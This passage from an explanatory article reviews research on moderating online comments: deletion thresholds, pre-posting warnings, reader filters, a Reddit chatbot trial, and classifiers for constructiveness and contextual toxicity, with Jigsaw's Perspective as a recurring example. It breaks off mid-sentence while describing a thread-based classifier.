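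Facebook used its own classifier, which scored comments for violence and incitement, a narrower category than toxicity. If a comment scored above one threshold, Facebook hid it from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned its author.

The researchers could not ethically leave violent comments up at random, so they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares comments that scored just above and just below each threshold. Suppose the threshold for deletion is 0.9. A comment scoring 0.901 is almost the same as one scoring 0.899, but Facebook is much more likely to delete the first. If what happens afterwards changes abruptly at 0.9, deletion is probably the cause.

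The threshold did not settle every case, because users could report comments below it and other systems could spare comments above it. The researchers allowed for this by dividing one jump at the threshold by another:

effect of deletion = change in later behaviour / change in the probability of deletion

If crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%, and threads just above it average 0.5 fewer rule-breaking comments afterwards than threads just below it, then each deletion prevents an estimated one rule-breaking comment (0.5 divided by the 0.5 increase in the probability of deletion).

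The table shows the main results for threads with at most 20 comments beforehand, about 80% of the total, and for authors who had not recently broken the rules. The middle column gives the average just below the deletion threshold. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Later behaviour | Average below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
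| Rule-breaking comments in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Author's posts and comments in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Author's rule-breaking comments in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |

Most of the improvement in the threads came from people other than the original author. Even with that author's comments excluded, deletion prevented an estimated 0.88 rule-breaking comments per thread. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that removing the first offence can stop a conversation from deteriorating.

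But deletion also cut the total number of comments in the threads by roughly half. Rule-breaking comments fell by just over 60%, so much of that drop may reflect people saying less. That is still a benefit if the missing comments were mostly quarrelling, but the study does not show how many of them were worth reading.

For threads that already had more than 20 comments, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether deletion helped or hurt. The researchers suggest that people are less likely to notice any single comment in a long thread.

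Among first-time offenders, the drop in overall activity faded within a month, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted. Over 28 days, they had about 0.19 fewer comments hidden or deleted. Repeat offenders had 0.28 fewer, but Facebook also suspended them for a day, so deletion may not explain the whole drop.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour in the thread or by its author, but it did reduce the number of people who saw the comment. Because Facebook normally hid comments just below the deletion threshold, the figures in the table mostly compare deletion with hiding. They may therefore understate the benefit of deleting a comment over leaving it fully visible.

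The study measures rule-breaking by counting the comments Facebook hid or deleted. An insult that the system overlooked would not count, so the results show that deletion reduced the offences Facebook could detect, not that people became kinder. The results also apply only to comments near the thresholds Facebook had chosen, and deleting milder comments might have different effects.

### Warning people before they post

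A warning leaves the decision to the author, so a false alarm does less harm. Coral's customers used Perspective this way, as did the Spanish newspaper El País. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw was encouraged by the video game League of Legends, where 92% of players reportedly changed their behaviour after automated warnings about abusive remarks. The best experiment on warnings found a much smaller effect.

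Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, ran that experiment on Twitter, where all three worked at the time. For six weeks in early 2021, when someone tried to post an English reply that Twitter's own classifier flagged as offensive, the company randomly assigned that person to one of two groups. One group saw a prompt that let them post, edit or delete the reply, and the other saw no prompt. The experiment included 219,052 users, and nobody received more than two prompts a day.

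Before starting, the researchers checked whether the classifier was precise enough. Five people, who could see the parent tweet, judged each of 1,929 replies that would have triggered a prompt. In 95% of cases, a majority called the reply toxic. High precision is therefore possible on a real platform, at least for replies selected by a strict threshold. The check did not measure how many offensive replies the classifier missed.

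People posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged 37 less offensive, 60 equally offensive and three more offensive. In 18 cases the person had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

Overall, people in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 each instead of 6.20. They did not send significantly fewer replies in total, so the prompts didn't appear to silence them. The effect was small partly because most offensive replies didn't meet all the conditions for a prompt. People in the unprompted group wrote only about two each that met them.

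The prompts also seemed to influence later behaviour. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. But people responded less to the prompt as they saw it more often, cancelling 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

Other users' replies to prompted tweets were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%, compared with 3.1% for similar tweets in the other group). The difference is tiny for any one conversation, but it could add up across a platform as large as Twitter.

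The main weakness is that Katsaros and colleagues used the same classifier to trigger prompts and to count offensive replies. If someone learned to write "f\*\*\*" and the classifier gave it a lower score, the count would fall without any improvement in behaviour. Such disguises may account for some of the 6.4% reduction, but the human checks suggest they don't account for all of it. A majority of raters found 34% of edited replies non-toxic, and people cancelled other replies altogether.

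OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers, tested similar warnings with Perspective as part of its moderation system. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* reports the company's own results from more than 400,000 comments by 50,000 users on sites including AOL, Newsweek and Salon. The test began in May 2020, and half the traffic received warnings.

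| Response to the warning | Share |
|---|---|
| Posted the comment unchanged | 36% |
| Edited it | 34% |
| Tried to post it again by another route | 18% |
| Gave up | 12% |

Just over half of the edited comments, or about 18% of all those that drew a warning, improved enough to avoid automatic rejection. People edited more often on OpenWeb than on Twitter, perhaps because OpenWeb could still reject an unchanged comment, whereas Twitter published unchanged replies.

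OpenWeb's examples show that an edit might achieve little. One person changed "pos liar" to "liar", and another put spaces between the letters of "bstrd". A third replaced a string of insults with "Waters you're headed to hell!!", which the company classed as reshaping the comment. OpenWeb reports that approval rates were 2% to 4% higher among users who received warnings, but gives no margin of error. It was also selling the feature, and it measured success by whether its own moderation process approved the comments. The test supports the finding that many people will edit a comment when asked, but is weak evidence that conversations became more civil.

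### Letting readers filter

Jigsaw's browser extension Tune let each reader, rather than the publisher, set the threshold by turning a dial that Jigsaw's *Research* page compares to a volume control. Tune hid comments above the chosen level only on that reader's screen.

Letting readers set their own threshold makes sense because people disagree so much about what is toxic. Someone who enjoys rough arguments can leave the threshold high, and someone who has just endured a week of abuse can lower it. A mistake affects only whether one reader sees one comment. But as Rieder and Skop point out, the harmful material remains available to anyone who wants it. If a stranger posts a woman's address and urges people to visit her, hiding the post from her may even leave her less able to protect herself.

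### Talking to people after a removal

*Taming Toxic Talk* tested whether a chatbot could persuade Reddit users whose comments had been removed to behave better. Moderators of seven communities took part. To reduce the risk of inviting someone by mistake, the researchers also required the removed comment to have a Perspective score of at least 0.7 if a human had removed it, or 0.85 if an automatic system had.

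The researchers invited almost 7,400 people between August 2023 and April 2024, and 893 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned these volunteers either to talk with a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. Because both groups were made up of volunteers, a difference between them could not simply reflect the sort of person who volunteers.

The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. One used no particular style of argument, one told stories, and one appealed to the community's rules. Many participants found them condescending. The researchers then tried opening more gently, either by asking what makes an online conversation productive or by inviting people to discuss something they had done online and weren't proud of.

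The gentler approach produced better conversations. The share in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, and the share containing hostility fell from 29% to 11%. However, only 9% of people accepted the invitation, compared with 20% when it mentioned the removed comment.

Neither approach measurably changed how people behaved afterward. The researchers compared the average toxicity score of each person's comments, and the share scoring at least 0.5, in the four weeks before and after the removal. They also checked whether moderators removed further comments and, in the second round, whether Reddit suspended the account. None of these measures differed significantly between the chatbot and control groups.

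One likely reason is that the people who had thoughtful conversations were rarely toxic to begin with, so they had little room to improve. People with higher toxicity scores before the trial were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. It is also easier to tell a patient listener that you regret an insult than to hold back the next time someone provokes you.

The trial doesn't rule out that chatbots can help. It had fewer than 900 participants across five chatbots and two control groups, so it could have missed a modest effect. The chatbots also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have surpassed. Still, the result is a reason not to judge such a tool by how remorseful people sound when they talk to it.

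### Who provoked whom

Acting on single comments works best when a comment's words alone are enough to judge it. A classifier can catch an obvious insult or threat before anyone replies, and no team of moderators can read millions of comments that fast. Deciding who is responsible for a quarrel also requires reading what other people have said.

Suppose the woman whose brother has just started work at the library answers the stranger's sneer with "Go to hell, you pathetic little man." Her reply will probably score far higher than his comment. A site that deletes high-scoring comments would then remove her reply and leave the insult to her brother, while a site that issues warnings would ask her to reconsider, not him.

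Rieder and Skop similarly criticize the concept of "toxicity" itself for not distinguishing trolling or an intent to harm from justified outrage. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that people defending themselves might see a prompt as unjustified and as an obstacle to answering an attack.

Several participants in the Reddit trial said that someone had provoked them or that the chatbot lacked the context to judge their comment. The researchers had given the chatbot the text of the removed comment, but such complaints are hard to assess from that text alone. Some were surely excuses. One participant first defended a comment by pointing to what the other person had said, then agreed that the comment had been a mistake. A moderator would need to read the exchange to know how much of the defence was true.

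A threshold can also miss persistent harassment. If one person posts "Still here?" under everything a woman writes for a month, each comment may score close to zero. Jigsaw designed Perspective to score comments without information about their authors, partly to protect privacy, and advised against using the scores to judge a person's character. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a score can't show that one person is repeatedly targeting another.

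A copy of Jigsaw's documentation lists support for context as "coming soon". A tool that could use the conversation might, for example, warn people when it is turning hostile. Until then, a moderator who wants to know who started a quarrel has to read the thread.

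## Scoring constructive qualities as well as toxicity

Removing the toxic comments from a discussion doesn't make the rest worth reading. "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!" is friendly, but it gives other readers nothing to think about or answer. A publisher who wants to put good comments at the top needs a way to recognise them, and several research groups have built classifiers to do this.

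Most of them call the quality they look for constructiveness, but they define it differently. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of Jigsaw and two Canadian universities, defines constructive comments as those that contribute to the conversation. Its detailed criteria come from an earlier survey of internet users, who said that such comments try to start a civil dialogue, stay relevant to the article, address specific points and support them with evidence.

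*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) uses "constructive" mainly for comments that object to hostility or support its target. Replying "That was a cruel thing to say" to the stranger who sneered at the woman's brother would be constructive in this sense, but the reply contains no evidence and might not meet the survey's definition. A well-argued comment about bus fares might meet only the survey's definition.

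Other researchers judge a discussion by its results instead of its wording. Kolhatkar and colleagues cite a 2016 study of a team game in which a discussion counted as constructive if the players did better after it than they had on their own. This test is clear, but few comment sections have a score that discussion could improve.

### Constructive, toxic, both or neither

Kolhatkar and colleagues found comments of all four kinds on the website of the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper.

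| | Constructive | Not constructive |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Calls Donald Trump a "misogynist, racist buffoon" and Hillary Clinton power-hungry, then argues for choosing a better female candidate | "Another load of tosh from a GTA Liberal." (GTA is the Toronto area.) |
| Not toxic | Calls a childcare plan a bid for votes, and supports this with a story about a political strategist | "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!" |

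Across 12,000 of the newspaper's comments, raters' judgements of constructiveness had almost no correlation with Perspective's toxicity scores (−0.02). The newspaper had already moderated the comments, so few were very toxic, and the two qualities might conflict more on a site with more toxic comments. But when crowd workers judged toxicity too, Kolhatkar and Taboada's *Constructive Language in News Comments* found that it was only slightly less common in constructive comments (18%) than in the others (21%).

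A moderator can't find the best comments by looking for the lowest toxicity scores. Removing every toxic comment will also remove some arguments that readers consider worthwhile.

### How raters judged single comments

To train a classifier, Kolhatkar and colleagues paid crowd workers to label the 12,000 comments, which readers had posted under opinion articles between 2012 and 2016. Three to five workers judged each comment after reading the article. They recorded whether they agreed with the comment's view, ticked characteristics such as "provides evidence" or "is sarcastic", and decided whether the comment was constructive overall. For 6,516 comments, a majority of the workers who judged the comment called it constructive.

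The raters agreed more than is usual for such tasks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, compared with 0.45 for the personal attacks in *Ex Machina*. The checklist may have helped by drawing everyone's attention to the same features. Dencker and colleagues used a different definition and got 0.45 for English comments and 0.36 for Danish ones, even though their raters were trained students.

Raters were more likely to call a comment constructive if they agreed with it (a correlation of 0.56). To test whether the label meant more than agreement, Kolhatkar and colleagues took comments that had divided the raters and paired a rater who agreed with the comment's view with one who disagreed. The two gave the same verdict on constructiveness 81% of the time. A rater's politics therefore can't explain most of the verdicts, though it may influence some.

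A statistical model of the raters' verdicts also shows how much each characteristic they ticked mattered. Lack of substance counted most against a comment, with a weight of −1.17, followed by irrelevance to the article (−0.84). Disrespect (−0.39) and provocation (−0.38) mattered much less, which is why an insulting comment could still get a favourable verdict. Contributing something substantial and encouraging dialogue counted most in a comment's favour (0.77), just ahead of offering a solution (0.74).

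A professional moderator who checked 100 of the comments agreed with the crowd on 87. She judged most of the other 13 more harshly than the crowd did. For example, the crowd approved of "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted", but she objected that it left no room for any other view.

### The problem of length

Kolhatkar and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of the comments and tested them on the rest. They reported F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only when both precision and the true positive rate are high. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted the raters' verdicts.

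| Information used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Length of the comment, its sentences and its words | 0.93 |
| Readability, spelling and similar measures | 0.90 |
| Signs of argument, such as "therefore" | 0.76 |
| Perspective's toxicity-related scores | 0.67 |
| Perspective's scores for attacks on authors, commenters or the publisher | 0.60 |
| All of these and a few others together | 0.91 |
| The full text, read by a BERT language model | 0.93 |

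The toxicity scores were of no use for this task because they did no better than a program that called every comment constructive, which would score about 0.70 on the usual version of F1. Four simple measures of length did as well as a language model given the full text.

Length is some evidence that a comment is constructive, since it takes more than a few words to make an argument and support it. But anyone can pad a comment, and a site that promoted long comments would soon get more of them. Length was also less informative on other sites. When the researchers trained on comments from the Globe and Mail and tested on comments from the New York Times and Yahoo News, the F1 score from counting words and sentences fell to 0.82. BERT's fell to 0.84, which was still only slightly better.

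The constructive examples in that second test were comments that New York Times moderators had picked for praise, and the others came from Yahoo threads that raters had judged not constructive. A classifier can therefore do well partly by distinguishing Times readers from Yahoo readers. The method also labels a thoughtful comment as not constructive if it came from one of those Yahoo threads. Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017), in *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments*, had trained an earlier classifier on the same kind of mixture.

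Kolhatkar and colleagues recommend a convolutional neural network, which detects telling phrases anywhere in a text. It achieved an F1 of 0.92 on the Globe and Mail comments and relied less on comment length than BERT did. Among misclassified comments, the correlation between score and length was 0.32 for the convolutional network and 0.56 for BERT. But the network still relied on length to some extent, since the comments it wrongly accepted averaged 59 words and those it wrongly rejected averaged 49.

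Before relying on such a classifier, a site should check whether it can tell good comments from bad ones of about the same length. If it can't, a word count would work as well with less computation.

### Jigsaw's bridging attributes

In April 2024 Jigsaw added a set of "experimental bridging attributes" to Perspective, as Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024) reported. Perrigo, in *Google's Jigsaw expands Perspective API, a set of ML tools*, counted seven, including nuance. Like toxicity scores, they rate individual comments, but for qualities that might help people understand one another. In research on social media, "bridging" often means promoting posts that people on opposing sides both approve of, whereas Jigsaw's attributes use no information about who approves of a comment.

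In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) describe the classifiers that their employer, Jigsaw, had built for three constructive qualities by November 2023. Like the toxicity classifier, these were trained to predict the fraction of raters who saw the quality in a comment. The table gives the AUC of each.

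| Attribute | What the comment does | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | Makes specific or well-reasoned points that add to an understanding of the topic, without disrespect or provocation | 0.857 |
| Curiosity | Asks for clarification, or asks a further question, to understand a person or topic better | 0.873 |
| Personal stories | Describes an experience of the author or of someone the author knows | 0.957 |

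Personal stories were probably the easiest to detect because people rarely dispute whether a comment tells one. Whether a point is well reasoned is a matter of opinion.

Jigsaw's definition of constructiveness rules out disrespect, but the raters of the Globe and Mail comments could call an insulting comment constructive. The comment about Trump and Clinton would therefore count as constructive only under the Globe and Mail raters' approach. Comparing two studies of "constructive comments" requires checking which definition each one used.

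The documentation for these classifiers gives "What did you mean by that?" as an example of a comment that might score 0.8 for seeking understanding. The comment would get the same score whether it followed a confusing remark, where it probably does seek understanding, or an insult, where it may be a challenge to a fight.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, planned to use the nuance attribute in an experiment but dropped it because it mostly tracked comment length, which they attribute to poor training data. They also stopped using the profanity score to push content down because it flagged too many constructive comments.

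Jigsaw has also published 44,000 comments labelled for subtler faults, including sarcasm, antagonism and condescension. These can spoil a discussion even if none of the comments is toxic enough to remove.

### What happened when researchers re-ranked comments

Saltz and colleagues tested whether putting high-scoring comments first improves readers' opinion of a comment section. They showed 460 American news readers mock-ups with ten comments each, based on two New York Times articles. One article was a political opinion piece and the other was a guide to New York restaurants. A control group saw comments in the site's own order, and three other groups saw the comments that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

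The table shows average ratings of the political comments. Hostility is how likely a newcomer seemed to get hostile replies, and respect is how confident participants were that other commenters would treat them respectfully. Hostility is rated from 1 to 5, and the other scales run from 1 to 4.

| Rating | Control | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |
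| Respect | 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| Informativeness | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Interest | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the effect of constructiveness on respect. The largest difference, in informativeness, was substantial, at a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Even in the improved versions, participants thought a newcomer would probably get hostile replies.

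The constructiveness ranking also made the commenters seem more favourable to Republican voters (2.62 out of 5, compared with 2.24), but no ranking significantly changed how they seemed to feel about Democratic voters. No ranking made people significantly more likely to say they would read the comments on a similar article. Putting personal stories first had no significant effect on any rating of the political comments.

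The results were different for restaurant comments, where personal stories and constructiveness each raised informativeness by about a third of a point and nothing else differed significantly from the control group. People looking for somewhere to eat wanted to hear about meals, and comments that asked questions seemed less informative to them than stories or reasoned points. A site would therefore need to choose attributes separately for each kind of article.

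The study has serious limits. Each group saw only one set of ten comments per article, so a few unusually good or bad comments could have influenced the averages. Some participants found the long constructive comments exhausting. Participants couldn't post anything, and the mock-ups left out replies, so the ratings of hostility and respect are guesses about how conversations would go.

Stray and colleagues ran a much more realistic experiment. They recruited people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer to install a browser extension that could rearrange what those sites showed them. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five new rankings, which ran for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

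Two of the rankings used Perspective. One moved posts and comments up according to their average score on several bridging attributes, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other did the same but also moved content down for negative qualities such as insults and moral outrage. The remaining three rankings came from a competition among researchers. One added news, one showed posts that defied political stereotypes, and one favoured posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

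The main outcome was affective polarisation, the difference between how people feel about their own party and the other one. It fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings, a statistically significant but very small effect. On a 0-to-100 warmth scale, the gap between the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

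Promoting bridging content alone did not significantly reduce polarisation, but promoting it while also demoting toxic content did, by 0.042 standard deviations. The results of the two rankings did not differ significantly, so they don't establish that demoting toxic content added to the effect. Adding news reduced polarisation by about as much, 0.044 standard deviations, without using Perspective.

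Across the five rankings, the researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit (0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day) and slightly more on X (0.32 minutes). They also reported somewhat worse experiences on the sites (0.038 standard deviations). The news and stereotype rankings accounted for most of that decline, and the ranking that combined bridging with toxicity scores did not make experiences significantly worse.

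Changing a whole platform could have a larger effect, because the extension couldn't alter what people saw on their phones and nobody else had a reason to write differently. However, only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. Jigsaw also helped fund the two Perspective-based rankings.

Even this experiment provides little evidence about conversations, because Stray and colleagues measured what participants thought of their political opponents, not whether participants argued with them more productively. They have left the toxicity of what participants wrote for a later paper.

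### From good comments to good conversations

A thread can be full of constructive comments without being a constructive conversation. A careful argument may get no reply, and five people can each post a well-supported essay without responding to one another. The Globe and Mail labels can't show whether constructive comments lead to constructive conversations, because the comments were all the first in their threads and raters judged them individually. Raters who said that a comment encouraged dialogue were predicting how people would respond to it.

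In *Finding Good Conversations Online*, Napoles, Tetreault and colleagues (2017) judged whole threads, looking for engaging, respectful and/or informative conversations, which they call ERICs. Three people read each of 2,400 Yahoo News threads and decided whether it contained a clear and reasonably respectful exchange of ideas, opinions or information. For 1,400 of the threads, trained editors also labelled every comment, recording for instance whether it was persuasive, informative, mean or off-topic.

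About half of the threads qualified. The editors found this harder to judge than most qualities of single comments, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.48. The majority verdicts of editors and crowd workers matched on only 61% of the 300 threads that both groups judged.

Good threads tended to contain informative and persuasive comments and fewer mean ones. They also tended to contain more controversial comments, and people could disagree throughout a good thread. Neither thumbs-up nor thumbs-down votes from readers correlated with a thread's quality.

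Napoles, Pappu and Tetreault (2017), in *Automatically Identifying Good Conversations Online (Yes, They Do Exist!)*, then tested how well labels on individual comments predict how the whole thread is judged. They trained classifiers on 2,130 threads and tested them on 100 others from a later month.

| Information used | F1 on the test threads |
|---|---|
| Predicted comment labels | 0.69 |
| Human comment labels | 0.60 |
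| Wording, similarity between comments, votes and users' past behaviour | 0.70 |
| The same, plus predicted comment labels | 0.73 |

The classifier with an F1 score of 0.69 labeled almost every thread good. It caught 98% of the good threads, but its precision was only 53%. If half of the threads were good, labeling all of them good would have scored 0.67.

Adding predicted comment labels to the other information raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.73. The true positive rate rose from 64% to 68%, which is roughly two more of the about 50 good threads in the test and could easily be due to chance.

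Even the editors' comment labels predicted the thread verdict poorly, possibly because the classifier used only totals and averages, which ignore the order of the comments and who replied to whom. The classifier may also have had too few examples to learn from, and the thread verdicts were uncertain. *Using Latent Discourse Indicators to Identify Goodness in Online Conversations*, a later study of the Yahoo threads, reports that its model did better by inferring how people behaved in a discussion and analysing those behaviours together.

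What makes a thread good also varies between sites. When Napoles and colleagues applied their Yahoo classifier to debate forums, it scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.78 they got by giving every thread the more common label. A classifier trained on the forums themselves scored 0.91.

Two of the Yahoo threads show why labels on single comments can mislead. In one, someone says they don't understand the singer Sia, and another person calls them a lunatic. A third patiently explains that not everyone enjoys interpretive dance but that Sia's voice deserves some credit. The explanation is a decent comment, but the thread ends with "She sucks!!" and is not a good conversation.

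The other thread, from Napoles and colleagues, begins with a complaint about governments that force businesses to stay in the country. The first reply is "your solution is?", which the editors labelled negative and unpersuasive. But it prompts a proposal to lower the costs that government imposes, then an argument about who really pays company taxes and whether cutting them creates jobs. The editors judged the thread constructive. A classifier that gives high scores to long, well-supported comments would probably have ranked the question near the bottom, and one that detects curiosity could not have determined whether the question was sincere or a sneer.

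## How much the preceding comments change a judgement

Researchers collect two sets of ratings for the same comments to find out how often the preceding comments change a judgement. People who see at least the parent comment give in-context labels, and people who see only the comment being rated give out-of-context labels.

### Thirteen comments out of 250

In the Wikipedia experiment from *Toxicity Detection*, one group of raters saw comments without context, and another also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged every comment, and the researchers averaged and rounded each group's answers to a single yes or no. Of the 250 comments, the group without context called 11 toxic and the group with context called 16 toxic. The groups agreed on only seven toxic comments, while four were judged toxic only without context and nine only with it.

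These 13 changes come to only about 5% of comments because most comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages are harmless with or without context. But the groups disagreed about 13 of the 20 comments that either group considered toxic. A classifier that reproduced the out-of-context labels perfectly would agree with the in-context labels on 95% of comments, yet it would miss nine of the 16 comments that were toxic in context, a true positive rate of 44%.

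One comment that was judged toxic only when read in context was "Pigs Are People Too". It sounds like an animal rights slogan, but it answered a question about whether a user was a lesbian. Another comment, which was judged harmless once its context was known, included the words "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" A colleague had worried that readers might misinterpret a flame above a gay pride emblem, and the commenter was asking what the misinterpretation would be.

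Chance may account for some of the 13 changes. The two groups were different people, with only three judging each comment, and the study had no second out-of-context group to show how often two groups disagree when neither sees the context. Thirteen changes are also too few to show whether context usually makes comments look worse. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least nine of the 13 would be increases about 13% of the time.

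A larger collection gives better evidence of whether context raises or lowers toxicity ratings. Raters without context called 0.6% of 10,000 Wikipedia comments toxic, and raters with context called 1.5% of another 10,000 toxic. Because the two groups rated different comments, the comparison can't show which judgements context would have changed, but it suggests that labels made without context could underestimate the prevalence of toxicity on Wikipedia by more than half.

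### Opposite results on news sites and Twitter

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, a later study by several of the same researchers, used 10,000 news comments from the Civil Comments collection. Ten people had already rated each comment without seeing its parent comment, and the researchers paid five new people to rate it with the parent visible. With the parent visible, the share of raters who called the comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. When the researchers converted these shares to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of comments had the same label with and without the parent.

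The proportion of labels that changed, 5.3%, is almost the same as on Wikipedia, but the labels changed in the opposite direction. The Wikipedia raters had found more comments toxic when they saw the parent, but the later study says they had found fewer and describes its own result as consistent with the earlier one.

Part of the fall in the news scores could come from the number of people who rated each comment. Ten people are more likely than five to include someone who calls a harmless comment toxic. If every rater had a 3% chance of calling any comment toxic, and the parent made no difference, the score would fall for about 23% of comments, rise for 14% and stay the same for 64%, which is close to what the researchers found. They also report a similar downward trend in the yes-or-no labels, which the number of raters wouldn't produce, so the fall is probably real but smaller than the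 24.3% suggests.

In a study by Menini and colleagues (2021), raters judged about 8,000 tweets, first without context and then, three months later, with up to five earlier tweets from the conversation. The share they called abusive also fell, from 18% to 10%, as Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025) note in *Graphically Speaking*.

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined why labels had changed for 1,070 tweets, or 12%. Four out of five changes were from toxic to non-toxic. One of the three researchers read all 1,070 tweets and judged that the context was needed in 55% of cases. In another 31%, the raters had made a mistake on one of the two occasions, and the remaining 14% were too unclear to have a right answer. On this reading, context changed the correct label for between 6% and 7% of all the tweets. That is one person's opinion,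 but it shows why a raw count of changed labels exaggerates the effect of context.

*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) used comments that Reddit moderators had removed. All were the first in their threads, so the context was the post's title and image instead of a parent comment. On a subset of 500 comments, left-leaning and centrist raters called more comments toxic when they saw the context than without it, while right-leaning raters called fewer toxic.

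| Study and raters | Comments | Context | Toxic without context | Toxic with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxicity Detection*, small set | Random, Wikipedia | Parent and title | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| *Toxicity Detection*, large sets | Random, Wikipedia | Parent and title | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Menini and colleagues | Tweets | Up to five earlier tweets | 18% | 10% |
| Madhyastha and colleagues, left-leaning | Removed, Reddit | Title and image | 27.4% | 34.8% |
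| Madhyastha and colleagues, centrist | Removed, Reddit | Title and image | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| Madhyastha and colleagues, right-leaning | Removed, Reddit | Title and image | 10.2% | 4.8% |

The choice of comments probably explains much of the disagreement. Context can only lower the toxicity rating of a comment that already looks toxic, and only raise the rating of one that looks harmless. Almost every comment in a random sample from Wikipedia looks harmless, so there are many more comments whose ratings could rise. The tweets included a lot of swearing that raters did not find offensive once they saw the conversation. In one, a user swore about snakes in reply to news that a missing man had been found inside a python.

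The raters' task also differed. Raters of Wikipedia comments tended to ignore the context when the researchers showed them more of the discussion, so the researchers began asking whether the parent comment was more toxic than the reply, less toxic or equally toxic. That made raters read the parent comment, but it may also have made them more alert to toxicity. Madhyastha and colleagues asked their in-context raters to judge the comment, title and image as a whole, so a vile image could have led them to label a mild comment toxic.

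The platform may matter too, since Wikipedia editors are usually trying to finish an article together, unlike strangers commenting on a news story. No study here changed the platform while keeping the sampling, raters and questions the same, so their results can't be used to separate these explanations.

### Why classifiers gained so little from the parent

If context changes how people judge a comment, a classifier should predict better when it is also given the parent comment. *Toxicity Detection* tested this on the larger Wikipedia collection, using in-context labels as the correct answers. The table gives the AUC for several classifiers with and without the parent. The first two were trained on in-context labels, and the others on much larger collections labelled without context.

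| Classifier | Comment alone | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, a small network that reads text in sequence | 0.564 | 0.580 |
| BERT | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| BERT trained on 100,000 news comments | 0.781 | 0.817 |
| Perspective | 0.793 | 0.819 |

None of these gains was reliable. Perspective's result rose by 0.026, but each of its two figures had a standard error of almost 0.03. Encoding the parent separately, instead of joining the two texts, raised BERT's result only to 0.745, and a version of BERT given neither context nor in-context labels did better than either method, at 0.759.

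The researchers suggest two explanations. The more convincing one is that the classifiers had too few examples to learn from. Each training set of in-context labels contained only about 90 toxic comments, and each test set about 30. The other is that context-sensitive comments were too rare to affect the results. That would be a good explanation for a measure such as accuracy, which depends mostly on the harmless majority. It is weaker for AUC, which compares toxic comments with non-toxic ones, because in the small experiment more than half of the comments that were toxic in context had looked harmless alone.

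When the researchers in the news study put the parent in front of each comment and sent both to Perspective, its average error hardly changed across the whole collection. Adding the parent clearly reduced the error for context-sensitive comments, those whose in-context and out-of-context scores differed by at least 0.2. Perspective's errors were still larger for these comments than for the rest, with or without the parent.

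This may not mean that Perspective used the content of the conversations. Most context-sensitive comments in the collection seemed more toxic alone than in context, so putting almost any inoffensive text in front of them would lower their scores and bring them closer to the in-context labels. The average parent comment was 69 words long, or about 400 characters. If Perspective's 501-character limit already applied, the tool was scoring the parent and only the first hundred or so characters of a typical reply. Repeating the test with parents from unrelated threads would show whether the tool was using the conversation.

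### Following the chain of replies

A parent comment is sometimes no more informative than the reply. Nouri and colleagues give the example of "No u", a comment in a chain of insults that began with a homophobic remark three steps earlier. They built a classifier that can follow such a chain and tested it on about 25,000 Reddit comments, rated by people who had read the whole preceding thread. The raters recorded needing that context for about a third of the abusive comments.

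The classifier treats a thread as a network in which each comment connects to the one it answers and to the original post. To limit the size of the network, it keeps roughly what Reddit shows someone who is writing a reply: the post, its most popular replies, and the chain that leads to the comment in question. BERT converts each comment to a vector. The classifier then updates every vector by mixing in those of the neighbouring comments:

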